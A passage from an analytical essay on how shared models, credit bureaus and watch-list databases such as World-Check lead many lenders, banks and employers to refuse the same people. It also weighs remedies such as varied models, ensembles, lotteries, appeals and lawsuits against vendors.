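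In a separate test, Bowen and colleagues compared the interest rates GPT-4 Turbo proposed for 1,000 approved loans with the rates real lenders had charged, without telling the model the borrowers' race. They describe the correlation as strong, although their figures imply it was only about 0.4. The test also compared only interest rates, so it doesn't show whether the model would refuse the same people lenders do. Some of the agreement probably came from the credit score, which lenders also use and which had the largest influence on the model's rates. Once the researchers accounted for the score, the model's rates no longer significantly predicted who would fall behind on payments.

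Automated lenders can also make the same mistake if their models were all trained on data from a period that no longer resembles the present. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2026), a study presented at the American Finance Association's annual meeting, compared US car lenders before and after the pandemic began. Some relied entirely on automated decisions, while others sent some applications to human underwriters. Once the pandemic began, the fully automated lenders faced higher default risk than the mixed ones and raised prices to pass part of the cost on to customers.

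Lenders may differ in ways besides automation, so Khoei also compared loans within individual lenders. These lenders used cut-offs to decide whether a person or a program reviewed an application, and applicants just on either side of a cut-off should be much alike. Defaults rose for the automated loans relative to those that people had reviewed. Khoei concludes that models trained on pre-pandemic data misjudged borrowers who were more exposed to the shock.

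The study covers loans that lenders made, so it detects only mistaken approvals. The same outdated models may also have refused people who would have repaid, but default records can't show this.

### Legal rules aimed at the shared source

US law gives rejected borrowers a way to trace a refusal to shared data. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, as later amended, a lender that refuses someone wholly or partly because of a credit report must name the bureau that supplied it. The lender must also tell the applicant that the bureau did not make the decision, and that they have 60 days to request a free copy of the report and can dispute any errors. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to the main reasons for the refusal.

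If the bureau corrects an error, every lender that later consults its file sees the correction, so one dispute can remove the cause of many refusals. But the other two bureaus may still have the same error. Disputes are little help to someone with a thin file, which can be accurate and still contain too little information for lenders. And the duty to name the source applies to credit reports, so two lenders whose software runs on the same language model don't have to tell applicants about the model.

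In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice placed responsibility on the shared source of credit information. A lender had refused a person credit after receiving negative information about them from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA told the person their score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

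The court held that producing the score is an automated decision under the EU's data protection law if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent, and the law requires safeguards such as a way to contest them. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection, because the rule would not cover the bureau and the lender would not know enough about the score to explain it.

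The court did not set a precise test for how much reliance counts as strong, and a lender that treats the score as one factor among many may fall outside the ruling. The court ruled only on credit scores, but the same reasoning could apply to a hiring vendor whose recommendations employers nearly always follow.

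## Account closures and shared watch lists in compliance

Banks also turn away people who want only an ordinary account. The law requires a bank to check its customers for signs of money laundering, which means disguising criminal proceeds as legitimate income. The bank first confirms who the customer is and, for a company, who owns it. It then looks up the names in sanctions lists and commercial databases, gives the customer a risk rating, and asks riskier customers for more documents, such as proof of where their money came from. Once the account is open, software flags unusual payments. Staff investigate these and report suspected crimes to the authorities, but they usually aren't allowed to tell the customer.

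Opening an account is a threshold decision, so if banks refuse the same people, more people go without one.

### Lopsided costs

A bank that wrongly accepts a customer may be fined, while one that wrongly refuses a customer loses only the profit on the account. Suppose a bank expects to earn $\pi$ from an honest customer and to lose $L$ on a money launderer. It does better to refuse anyone whose chance of being a launderer is above

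$$q^* = \frac{\pi}{\pi + L}$$

If an honest customer earns the bank $100 and a dishonest one costs it $50,000, the bank would refuse anyone with more than about a 0.2% chance of being dishonest. That includes a customer who is 99.7% likely to be honest.

Suppose that 1% of the money transfer firms in a region launder money, and that each of ten banks runs an independent check that is right 80% of the time. A firm that passes one bank's check has a 0.25% chance of being a launderer, and one that fails has a 3.9% chance.

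| Loss on a launderer | Bank refuses above | Firms that pass the check | Firms that fail it | Honest firms refused by all ten banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 9.1% | Accepted | Accepted | None |
| $5,000 | 2.0% | Accepted | Refused | 1 in 10 million |
| $50,000 | 0.2% | Refused | Refused | All |

In the last row, even a firm that passes the checks is too risky to accept. All ten banks therefore refuse the whole class, although they share no software and don't know one another's decisions. This is de-risking, in which a bank drops or refuses whole classes of customers instead of judging the risk of each. The result is sensitive to small changes, since the banks would accept firms that passed if each honest firm earned them $127 instead of $100, or if the checks were right 84% of the time instead of 80%.

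Banks can also get their view of a class of customers from the same source. After September 11, 2001, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, described nonprofit organisations as "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists. *Heat versus Light* (Nance, Tsingou and Kay, 2021), a study of de-risking, reports that FATF had no real evidence for this. FATF dropped the wording in 2016 and asked for measures proportionate to each organisation's risk. Two years later, a compliance official at a large international bank complained that US examiners were still asking for lists of the nonprofits the bank served.

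In a 2016 survey of US nonprofits, two-thirds of those with international accounts reported trouble getting financial services, though only 15% had it regularly. They named Europe most often as the destination of delayed transfers, ahead of the Middle East and North Africa. This could mean that fear of terrorism doesn't fully explain the delays, but nonprofits may just send more transfers to Europe, since the survey counted how often respondents named each region.

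### How one entry can reach many banks

Many banks look customers up in the same commercial databases. The best known is World-Check, which Thomson Reuters used to own and Refinitiv, part of the London Stock Exchange Group, now runs. According to Middle East Eye, 49 of the world's 50 biggest banks used it at the time of a 2015 BBC investigation. When the law firm Brett Wilson (2017) wrote about it, World-Check had a reported 2.5 million profiles and was growing by 25,000 a month. *Have compliance databases gone too far?* (2025), by the law firm Gherson, puts the total at over six million.

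According to Refinitiv's *World-Check Privacy Statement* (2025), World-Check lists people whom public sources link to sanctions, to a ban on serving as a company director, or to crimes such as fraud and smuggling, even if they have only been accused. It also lists "politically exposed persons", such as senior officials and judges, whose positions could expose them to bribery, along with their close associates and sometimes their children. Its sources include government websites, news reports and people's own social media posts. Middle East Eye's *London mosque case exposes pitfalls of 'terror list' database* reports that World-Check has also drawn on Wikipedia.

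Refinitiv is formally correct when it says that a listing does not prevent anyone from doing business with its clients, who make their own decisions. But even a weak signal can lead every bank to close an account, because keeping a wrongdoer costs a bank far more than losing an honest customer. In the example above, a listing that raises a customer's estimated chance of wrongdoing from 0.1% to 0.3% puts that customer over the 0.2% limit at all ten banks.

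The best-documented case is Finsbury Park Mosque in north London. In 2014 HSBC closed its account, saying the mosque fell outside the bank's "risk appetite", and several other banks then refused to take it on. In June 2015 the mosque learned from the BBC that Thomson Reuters' World-Check database had listed it under "Terrorism", based on press reports from long before the mosque's reorganisation. The mosque sued for libel, and Thomson Reuters admitted that the allegation was false, apologised and agreed to pay damages, according to the court statement reprinted in Inforrm's *Statement in Open Court, World-Check database apologises to Mosque over “terrorism” allegation* (2017). IBTimes UK's *Businessmen, royal families, charities sue over Thomson Reuters terror database list* (2017) gives the damages as £10,000.

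The settlement established that the entry was wrong, but not that it caused the refusals. According to the court statement, the mosque only "infers" that it did, and HSBC declined to comment. If the inference is right, the refusals had a common cause, because the banks had read the same false entry. Some of the later banks may instead have refused because HSBC had closed the mosque's account, which would be a cascade. The mosque eventually opened an account with a Qatari bank, according to the Islington Tribune's *News agency’s ‘sorry’ over Finsbury Park Mosque ‘terrorism’ allegations*, so not every bank refused.

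Other cases also ended in settlements:

- Thomson Reuters accepted that it had listed the anti-extremism campaigner Maajid Nawaz under "Terrorism" in error and paid him damages, according to VICE News' *Secret Blacklist Grows Even After Journalists Placed on ‘Terror’ List*.
- Refinitiv paid the businessman Mehmet Baltaci £10,000 in 2023, and far more in legal costs, after he sued over a profile that wrongly flagged him as a terrorism risk. The Baron's *Database giant used by banks wrongly flagged up businessman as a terrorism risk* reprints the story.
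- In April 2026 Refinitiv agreed to remove the profiles of two children whom it had listed because their grandparents were Serbian politicians.

The children's case could have resolved more than the others. According to *Refinitiv Settles Children's World-Check Privacy Claim* (Beaver, 2026), it would have been the first trial to apply data protection law to a database of this kind. The claim relied partly on the UK version of the rule on automated decisions that the EU's Court of Justice applied to SCHUFA's credit scores. But the parties settled on the first day of the trial (Inforrm, *Law and Media Round Up*, 2026), so the court did not rule on whether a watch list's provider shares responsibility for what banks do with the list.

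It is also hard to find out where a watch list entry came from. Solicitors Journal's *Tian v Refinitiv Limited* reports that in 2026 the High Court dismissed a Chinese national's attempt to learn who was responsible for his entry, because he had not served the claim in time.

Unlike a US lender's notice about a credit report, HSBC's letter gave the mosque nothing to look up.

### Banks that lose their own accounts

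Banks can be refused accounts too. To send money abroad, a bank usually needs a correspondent account, which is an account at another bank that makes payments on its behalf. The World Bank's *The Decline in Access to Correspondent Banking Services in Emerging Markets* (2018) is based on visits to eight countries in 2017 and interviews with banks, regulators and money transfer firms. Banks in all eight had lost correspondents. The researchers chose most of the countries partly because de-risking was already a concern there, so the results don't show how common these losses were worldwide.

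The effects varied widely. One bank lost 25 correspondent accounts and opened 27 new ones. Another asked 42 banks in the US, Canada and Europe for an account, and only one agreed, after six months. A third bank went four months without any correspondent and could not meet some of its obligations.

Forty-one refusals out of 42 look correlated, but the reason the banks agreed isn't clear from the count. Banks sometimes have a good reason to agree. In one of the countries, every foreign correspondent dropped a prominent bank after it dismissed its top managers for money laundering and corruption offences.

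Money transfer firms and currency traders fared worst. In almost every country, correspondents had told local banks to stop serving money transfer firms. One local bank closed the accounts of 42 of its 56 currency traders to keep its correspondents. In another country, the share of currency traders with a foreign-currency account at a local bank fell from 80% in 2014 to 51% in 2017. A correspondent's rule can have the same effect as a model provider's because it applies to the customers of every bank that depends on that correspondent.

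The study also describes the possible start of a cascade. After one bank lost several correspondents, two agencies cut its credit rating, which could make other banks less willing to open an account for it.

The World Bank still found no effect on any of the eight economies as a whole. Most banks found replacements, though often on worse terms. Some money transfer firms stayed in business by moving money through personal accounts or having couriers carry cash, both of which are harder for the authorities to monitor.

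### The dispute over de-risking

Nance and colleagues accept that de-risking happens but find "substantial evidence" against the view of banks and many commentators that rules against money laundering, and the fines for breaking them, are to blame. They also find such evidence against the more dire predictions about the harm de-risking would do.

Nance and colleagues start with payment records from SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use. Between 2011 and 2019, the number of active correspondent relationships fell by 22%, but the number of payment messages rose by 45% and the value of payments by 22%. This is good evidence that cross-border payments did not collapse, but much weaker evidence about who lost access, because a few large correspondents can carry more payments while small customers lose their accounts. The total value of payments fell in 78 of 228 jurisdictions. The average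 number of countries with which banks had direct links fell by 41% in Melanesia, 36% in Polynesia and 33% in the Caribbean. Nance and colleagues acknowledge that payments might have grown faster without de-risking.

In a 2015 World Bank survey, 95% of large international banks said concerns about money laundering and terrorist financing were a cause of lost correspondent accounts, compared with only 48% of banking authorities and 19% of local and regional banks. Local and regional banks put more weight on low profits.

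None of these groups is a fully reliable source. Large banks know their own reasons but want lighter regulation. Local banks often had to guess, and those in the World Bank's later study complained that correspondents did not explain their decisions. Low profits and fear of fines are also more closely linked than they appear in the survey. In the formula above, a bank's limit depends on the profit from an honest customer relative to the loss from a bad one. An account that earns little is worth closing over a very small risk, and a banker could truthfully give either reason for closing it. The cost of checking customers further reduces the profit. A typical questionnaire for a new correspondent relationship ran to about 90 pages, and one large correspondent bank had entire teams for work that a few people used to do.

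Nance and colleagues also argue that fines were neither as new nor as threatening as banks suggested. The number of correspondents was already falling in 2011, before the large fines of 2013 and 2014. The International Monetary Fund calculated that fines related to money laundering and terrorist financing made up only 16% of banks' total misconduct costs. The largest US penalties followed repeated and serious violations, often of sanctions. HSBC's $1.9 billion penalty in 2012, for example, came after it knowingly failed to maintain proper controls.

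The decline began before the fines, so they did not start it, though they may have sped it up. Banks use many of the same customer checks for sanctions and money laundering, so a fine for either gives them a reason to refuse customers, although the distinction matters for legal reform. Nance and colleagues point out that HSBC's penalty was only 0.07% of its total holdings, but it was about 12% of that year's profits, which is a better measure of what a bank stands to lose. Their strongest point is that banks were not fined such sums for honest mistakes about single customers. If bankers understood this, they should have expected a much smaller loss from any one customer than the headlines implied.

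In *Blame Game*, a later book chapter, Nance and Tsingou suggest another explanation, arguing that large banks control access to international payments and gained political leverage by cutting correspondents. Critics had long said that the rules were ineffective, but regulators in Europe and the US began to reconsider them only after the closures. This shows that banks benefited from the closures, but not that they closed accounts in order to benefit.

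The arguments against the usual account therefore give good reason to think that fines were not the only cause, but weaker reason to think that they mattered little. Both sides rely mainly on counts of relationships and on the reasons people gave. These data don't show how many banks refused the same customer, and the SWIFT figures end in 2019.

### Parallel policies at the largest US banks

More recent evidence concerns business customers in the US. In an August 2025 executive order on "fair banking", President Trump told regulators to act against banks that refuse customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, then reviewed the nine largest.

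The OCC (2025) reported in its preliminary findings that most of the banks it reviewed had restricted lending for Arctic oil drilling and for new or expanded coal mines and plants between 2020 and 2023. Several restricted firearms businesses, and most restricted private prisons. The banks often cited the risk to their reputations. Some also required extra review of individual customers who had received bad press, so one hostile article could count against the same person at more than one bank.

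The OCC published its full report in October 2026. It had reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints and about 50,000 bank documents, according to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026). It concluded that all nine banks had policies that "may have led" to refusals or limits on service. The head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, went further and called the report "irrefutable evidence" that banks had discriminated. CBS News ran a similar headline, *Top U.S. banks dropped customers over political and religious views, regulator says* (2026).

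The preliminary findings are good evidence that the nine banks had similar policies, many of which appeared in the banks' own public reports, but weaker evidence that customers were excluded. A "restriction" could mean an outright refusal or just an extra approval, and a coal company that all nine banks turned away could still try others. The policies may be similar because every bank faced the same public pressure, or because banks copied one another's published commitments. The documents include decisions on individual customers, so the OCC could measure correlated refusals more directly by counting the customers that more than one of the nine banks refused.

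### AI agents in customer checks

Much of the work in customer checks is reading. When a customer's name matches a watch list, someone has to decide whether the customer is the listed person and whether the allegation matters. Language-model agents are well suited to this, but it is unclear how many banks use them for it. Most firms in the 2026 financial survey mentioned earlier ran internal workflows on outside models, but those workflows could be anything from drafting emails to screening customers.

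World-Check's founder, David Leppan, has complained that compliance systems are "swamping banks with false positives", according to Gherson. An agent that reliably told namesakes apart could help many people who are wrongly flagged, because every bank that used it would clear them. But those banks could also all repeat its mistakes.

Suppose a watch list wrongly flags a customer at ten banks. If human analysts judge the case independently and each clears such customers 70% of the time, the chance that all ten refuse is about six in a million. If all ten banks instead use the same agent, which clears 95% of such customers and gives every bank the same answer, the chance of refusal at any one bank falls from 30% to 5%, but the chance of refusal by all ten rises to 5%. The true difference would be smaller, because real analysts read the same entry and have the same incentive to refuse when in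 doubt, so their decisions are not fully independent.

The de-risking studies and the OCC's findings do not measure how often different banks' software flags the same customers. A regulator could measure this by giving several banks the same invented customer files, some with false watch-list matches, and comparing both alerts and final decisions across banks. This would also show whether any correlation came from the shared list or from how banks interpret it.

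### Rights to an account

The EU's Payment Accounts Directive of 2014 gives anyone legally resident in the EU, including asylum seekers and people with no fixed address, a right to a basic payment account. A person whom even one bank must accept is not shut out of the whole market, however correlated the other banks' refusals are. But a bank must still refuse if opening the account would break the rules against money laundering, so the right is weakest for people whom banks wrongly suspect of crime. The right also covers only consumers, so a mosque, a charity or a money transfer firm could not use it.

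The UK also requires its largest banks to offer basic accounts, and it has recently strengthened the rules on closures. For contracts made since April 28, 2026, a bank that closes an account must generally give 90 days' notice, up from two months, and a specific reason. A customer who knows the reason has a better chance of finding a false entry and correcting it before applying elsewhere. But there are exceptions where the bank suspects serious crime, so someone whom a database wrongly links to terrorism might still get no explanation. The closure rules also don't cover refusals to open an account.

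US regulators have concentrated on removing reputation as a reason for banks to refuse customers. In August 2025 the Small Business Administration ordered its lenders to stop debanking and report on their compliance, according to ICBA's *OCC releases findings on large bank debanking activities*. The OCC began to consider banks' debanking records when assessing their licence applications and their service to local communities. In April 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued a final rule that bars them from criticising a bank over risks to its reputation, as announced in the OCC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026). The Federal Reserve had proposed a similar rule in February, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026).

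The April rule binds regulators, so it removes one shared source of pressure on banks, but a bank may still worry about its reputation for its own reasons. Banks also still have a duty to prevent money laundering. They often gave financial crime as their reason for restricting cryptocurrency businesses, and they can continue to do so.

Penalties for wrongful refusals would directly reduce the imbalance in costs. In the earlier example, an expected penalty of $27 for each honest firm refused would lead the banks to accept the firms that passed their checks, just as $27 more profit would. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in October 2026 that it would take action against debanking, according to Compliance Week's *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (2026), but Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* suggests that limits on the bureau's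 authority could hinder the effort.

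## Varied models, lotteries, human review and appeal

Job applicants and most borrowers have no equivalent of the right to a basic bank account. The remedies proposed for them either make decision-makers differ from one another or give people a way past a refusal. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to compare these remedies, using the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks.

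### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a decision that people must get past to reach other opportunities, such as a college's admissions process or a résumé filter. Fishkin judges each bottleneck by its severity and its legitimacy, meaning how well it can be justified. Severity depends on the range of people and opportunities affected (pervasiveness) and on whether failing bars a person outright or only counts against them (strictness).

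Jain and colleagues illustrate the theory with a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams. In an imaginary society, warriors get all the wealth and respect, and a contest at age sixteen decides who becomes one. Even if the contest is fair and every child has had the same training, a child with no talent for fighting has no other route to a good life, and a child who would fight well may fail because the contest measures the wrong skills. Jain and colleagues conclude that severe bottlenecks need relief even when they are legitimate, and call for more kinds of opportunity and more ways of assessing people.

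A second contest would change who becomes a warrior but not how many people do. Hedden and Raghavan make the same point about a fixed number of jobs. Only more good positions would reduce the number of people left out.

By this test, one firm's degree requirement is strict but not pervasive, because it affects only that firm's applicants. A vendor's score that many recruiters treat as one factor among several is pervasive but not strict. A shared filter that rejects people automatically is both. Using different models at different firms makes each bottleneck less pervasive, while lotteries, human review and appeals make it less strict. The theory doesn't include a threshold for how severe a bottleneck must be before someone should act, or a rule for how much accuracy is worth giving up to relieve it.

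### Using different models

Adding a second supplier helps less if its model tends to refuse the same people as the first. In the first section's example of models with a correlation of 0.5, an applicant refused by one model has a 30% chance of being accepted by the next, compared with 60% if the models were independent. In the simulations with language models, more accurate models also tended to make more similar errors. Before paying for a second model, a company could run both on the same past applications and count how many refusals they share.

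Rewording the instructions is easier but probably reduces correlated refusals even less. Raghavan (2024, *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*) found that different prompts with the same purpose changed a language model's answers little, while switching models could change them a lot.

Another option is to vary the post-training data. The best support comes from the census experiments described earlier, in which training small prediction models on separate samples generally reduced shared failures with little effect on accuracy. The evidence for language models is indirect. Adding a modest number of examples sharply reduced false refusals in five language models, which shows that post-training data can change what a model refuses. Nobody has yet trained several versions of one language model on different hiring examples and checked whether they reject different applicants.

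That experiment would also need to measure accuracy. In the Olmo models, the stage of post-training that doubled the penalty for older applicants also brought the largest improvement in matching skills to jobs, so a firm that weakened this stage to get variety might get worse matches. New training data would also not affect a filter that the model provider places in front of every product.

### When competition rewards being different

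Raghavan argues that competition can produce variety without any rule requiring it. The paper's example is Scattergories, a word game in which players name, say, a fish beginning with S and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. A player who sees a rival using ChatGPT has a reason to use a different chatbot.

In Raghavan's model, each player who produces an answer of type $k$ receives

$$\frac{d_k}{s(C_k)}$$

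where $d_k$ is what the answer is worth to someone who alone gives it, $C_k$ is the number of players who give it, and $s$ rises with that number. Players can make a model's answers more or less random, but they can't change which answer it ranks first.

Suppose two players use the same model. The group accepts the model's top-ranked answer 90% of the time and its second-ranked answer 60% of the time. An accepted answer scores one point unless both players give it. If both always give the top answer, neither ever scores. If each gives the top answer 60% of the time and the second answer otherwise, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and each scores 0.36 points on average. If one player switches to a model that ranks the second answer first, both can always give their own model's top answer, and they average 0.9 and 0.6 points. The player who switched scores more than before, despite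 using a less accurate model.

Raghavan proves that competition increases variety, but not to the level that would be best for the players together. In the example, if both players kept the same model and gave each answer half the time, each would score 0.375 instead of 0.36. When language models played Scattergories, the best model depended on how much competition there was, and the results suggested that weaker models would keep some of the market.

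All this applies only where copying others puts a decision-maker at a disadvantage, as it partly does in hiring. As Hedden and Raghavan note, a firm that gathers new information can find good candidates whom its competitors' shared algorithm has overlooked. But in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, firms can end up sharing an algorithm even when they would all do better without it.

When screening customers for compliance, a bank has little to gain and much to lose by accepting someone whom others refuse. A lender has more to gain, because some of the people whom others refuse would repay. Competition may therefore do least for people who need a bank account.

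Variety also makes discrimination harder to detect. Hedden and Raghavan point out that when all firms share one ranking, an investigator can trace the outcomes to it. With many rankings, who gets a job also depends on how the rankings interact and which firm hires first.

### Combining many models into one

Hedden and Raghavan suggest building variety into a shared algorithm by combining the scores of many different models into one. They tested this ensemble in simulations with 1,000 candidates whose true values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each firm's estimate had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the ensemble gave every firm the average of all the estimates. The ensemble led to the best hires. Separate models did almost as well, and a single ordinary model was further behind.

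Averaging works because it uses all the firms' information in every decision. With ten firms, it reduces the standard deviation of the error from 0.5 to 0.16. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation falls only to 0.37.

An ensemble makes fewer mistakes than a single model but repeats them everywhere it is used, which matters more for threshold decisions. Suppose three lenders have access to three independent models, each of which judges 80% of applicants correctly. If every lender follows the majority of the three models, each misjudges only 10.4% of applicants, but they all misjudge the same people. If each lender uses a different model, each misjudges 20% of applicants, but only 0.8% are misjudged by all three.

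| | Each lender has its own model | All use the ensemble | All use one of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions at each lender | 80% | 89.6% | 80% |
| Would repay, but all three refuse | 0.8% | 10.4% | 20% |
| Would default, and all three refuse | 51.2% | 89.6% | 80% |

Compared with one shared model, the ensemble nearly halves the number of good borrowers who can't get a loan, but it still leaves 13 times as many without one as separate models do. Lenders would probably prefer the ensemble because it also keeps most bad borrowers from getting loans.

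Whether an ensemble protects applicants depends on the rule its owner chooses for combining the scores. An ensemble that accepted anyone whom at least one model accepted would exclude only 0.8% of good borrowers, the same share as separate models, but each lender would approve almost half of those who default. Hedden and Raghavan note more generally that a single algorithm can always match the results of many by simulating them.

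Ensembles may also discourage applicants from gaming the system. In a model that Hedden and Raghavan describe, gaming raises a person's score a lot on one measure, while real improvement raises it a little on all of them, so an average of many measures rewards improvement more than gaming.

Ensembles are hard to build in practice because someone has to collect all the inputs the separate models use. One firm may give a personality test and another may read applicants' social media, and it may not be worth adding either to a central system. For this reason, Hedden and Raghavan doubt whether ensembles are feasible. Bommasani and colleagues also raise the legal concern that employers who rely on one vendor, possibly pooling their data to train its models, may compete less for workers. So far the case for combining models across employers rests on theory and simulation.

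### Lotteries

Creel's preferred remedy is to add some randomness to the decisions. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, set out several ways to do this. The simplest is a weighted lottery based on Broome's view of fairness. If person $i$ has a claim of strength $c_i$, the chance of being drawn first is

$$\frac{c_i}{c_1 + c_2 + \cdots + c_n}$$

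and the draw continues among the remaining people until no places are left. When one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with a new kidney and another has a 49% chance, this is close to tossing a coin. When the chances are 99% and 1%, however, one time in a hundred the kidney goes to someone it almost certainly won't save. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected to Broome that such an outcome would be very unfair.

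Jain and colleagues therefore also propose a partial lottery, which gives some places to the strongest candidates and fills the rest at random from those near the cut-off. If ten firms share one ranking of 1,000 applicants and each interviews the top 200, the other 800 get no interview anywhere. With a partial lottery, each firm could instead interview the top 100 and fill its other 100 places with its own random draw from the 200 people ranked 101 to 300.

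If 80% of the top 100 would suit the job, 62% of the next 100 and 58% of the 100 after that, a firm without a lottery interviews 142 suitable people. With a lottery, it interviews 140 on average, or 1.4% fewer. The effect on exclusion depends on how many firms hold separate draws.

| Firms | No interview anywhere, without lotteries | No interview anywhere, with separate lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 800 |
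| 2 | 800 | 750 |
| 3 | 800 | 725 |
| 10 | 800 | 700 |

With ten firms, a borderline applicant has about one chance in a thousand of missing every interview, provided the draws are separate. If the vendor held one draw and sent the result to all ten firms, 800 people would again get no interview.

The 700 people ranked lowest gain nothing, and those ranked 101 to 200 now get five interviews on average instead of ten. Firms lose few suitable people through the lottery, but only because applicants on either side of the cut-off are similar. If just 30% of those ranked 201 to 300 suited the job, each firm would find 126 suitable people instead of 142, a loss of 11%.

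In a simulation by Jain and colleagues, decision-makers each chose a quarter of the candidates, using slightly different estimates of the candidates' claims. With more than two decision-makers, a partial lottery lowered expected accuracy by about 2% and reduced systemic exclusion by over 20%.

They also tested lotteries on 2003 Swiss records of 78,294 unemployed people who had received no assistance. The task was to give places on assistance programmes to people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. In the records, 44% of people were out of work that long. Giving places to the quarter with the highest predicted risk was right 63.3% of the time. Allocating half of the places by lottery among people near the cut-off reduced this accuracy by only 0.8%.

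Another method uses a lottery only for people whose predictions are uncertain. Jain and colleagues trained 11 versions of each model on random halves of the training data. Anyone whom all 11 versions put in the top quarter got a place outright. People whom only some versions put there entered a lottery for the remaining places, and their chances rose with the number of versions that had chosen them. The table compares this method with a lottery of the same size near the cut-off.

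| Type of model | Places drawn by lot | Correct with no lottery | Correct with lottery for uncertain cases | Correct with lottery near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14.0% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32.2% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree | 73.7% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

With the random forest, the programme could assign nearly a third of its places by lottery and lose 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. The decision trees disagreed so often that most places were assigned by lottery, which suggests that the original ranking had been fairly arbitrary for many people.

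These tests used real records, but nobody received or lost a place because of them. Lotteries are well established, and Jain and colleagues mention their use in allocating COVID-19 treatments and places at public schools and medical schools. None of these examples shows what happens when many employers that share a model each hold a lottery.

Lotteries can spread interviews over more people, but they cannot increase the number of people hired when the number of jobs is fixed. Jain and colleagues rule out lotteries in criminal trials, because each defendant deserves a judgment on the facts rather than a comparison with others. They also offer no reason to randomise an AI assistant's refusals of harmless questions, since nothing is scarce and the developer can reduce these mistakes directly.

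Human inconsistency already adds some randomness, but Jain and colleagues don't consider it a good substitute for deliberate randomization. Judges disagree with one another and with their own earlier decisions, yet social biases concentrate bad outcomes on the same groups.

A firm can also explore without a lottery by raising the scores of applicants it knows little about. It gives up some expected quality now in exchange for information it can use later. Hedden and Raghavan describe research using a Fortune 500 company's interview and hiring records, which found that such a method selected a more demographically diverse group than methods that ranked applicants only by estimated quality. But if every firm used the same adjusted scores, they would all still reject the same people.

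### Human review and appeal

An appeal helps most when the reviewer judges independently of the first decision and of other firms' reviewers. Suppose ten firms refuse someone who then appeals to all ten, and each appeal has a 20% chance of success. With ten independent reviewers, the chance that at least one appeal succeeds is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. If one shared model hears every appeal and always gives the same answer, the chance is only 20%.

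| How the appeals work | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Ten independent reviewers | 89% |
| Ten reviewers whose decisions have a correlation of 0.5 | 46% |
| Ten independent reviewers, but the person appeals only 12% of refusals | 22% |
| One shared model hears every appeal | 20% |
| Ten reviewers who each confirm the refusal without checking nine times in ten | 18% |

In the last row, ten human reviewers give the applicant a slightly worse chance than the shared model does, because each reviewer really considers only one appeal in ten. Ten independent reviewers and the shared model both grant an average of two appeals per person, but the shared model grants all ten appeals for one person in five and none for everyone else.

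Some evidence suggests that people follow an AI system's advice even when it is biased. In a 2025 experiment at the University of Washington, 528 people chose among job candidates with advice from a simulated AI system. With no advice or unbiased advice, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, they favoured the same race up to 90% of the time. But the experiment tested first decisions, and reviewers who know that an applicant has complained may look more carefully.

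The evidence from actual recruiters is mixed. The shortlisting figures mentioned earlier show that recruiters don't always follow an algorithm's advice. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which following algorithms' recommendations led firms to better or less conventional candidates, and other research in which people with algorithmic advice made more discriminatory decisions than people without it. Adding a human reviewer therefore doesn't guarantee independence or fairness. Hiding the machine's score until the reviewer has decided should make the review more independent, and so should giving the reviewer information the machine didn't have.

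How often people appeal matters as much as how reviewers decide. There seem to be no published figures for job applicants, but US health insurance gives some idea. When private Medicare plans refused to approve treatment in advance in 2023, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded at least partly, according to the health research organisation KFF. The success rate suggests that many people who would have won never appealed. It does not show that most refusals were wrong, since people probably appeal the strongest cases, often with new documents. Rejected job applicants have less reason to appeal than patients do, and many don't know that software turned them down.

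The low rate of appeal does keep the amount of human review manageable. For an average position in the pymetrics data, the models did not recommend about 1,000 applications. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 84 hours. If 12% of the rejected applicants appealed, reviewing their applications would take about 10 hours. Firms would have more to review if appealing became easy.

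Overturning a refusal also doesn't necessarily correct its cause. If one of ten firms reverses its rejection of an applicant, the other nine rejections still stand. One successful complaint to a source the firms share, like a dispute with a credit bureau, may therefore help the applicant more than ten appeals to the firms. Two lawsuits against hiring vendors try to apply a similar approach to the vendors' software.

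### Lawsuits against the shared vendor

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software unlawfully rejected his applications for more than 100 jobs. Suing the employers would have meant a separate dispute with each. In July 2024 a federal court in California held that Workday could be liable under anti-discrimination law as an "agent" of the employers that use its tools, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024).

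Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that the court allowed more of the case to proceed in June 2026. Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss a claim that the software screens people out using "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, such as employment gaps. If the claim is true, the software could contribute to the cascade through employment gaps described earlier. The judge also held that California's anti-discrimination law can apply to Workday even when the applicants and jobs are in other states, because the company allegedly acted from its California headquarters.

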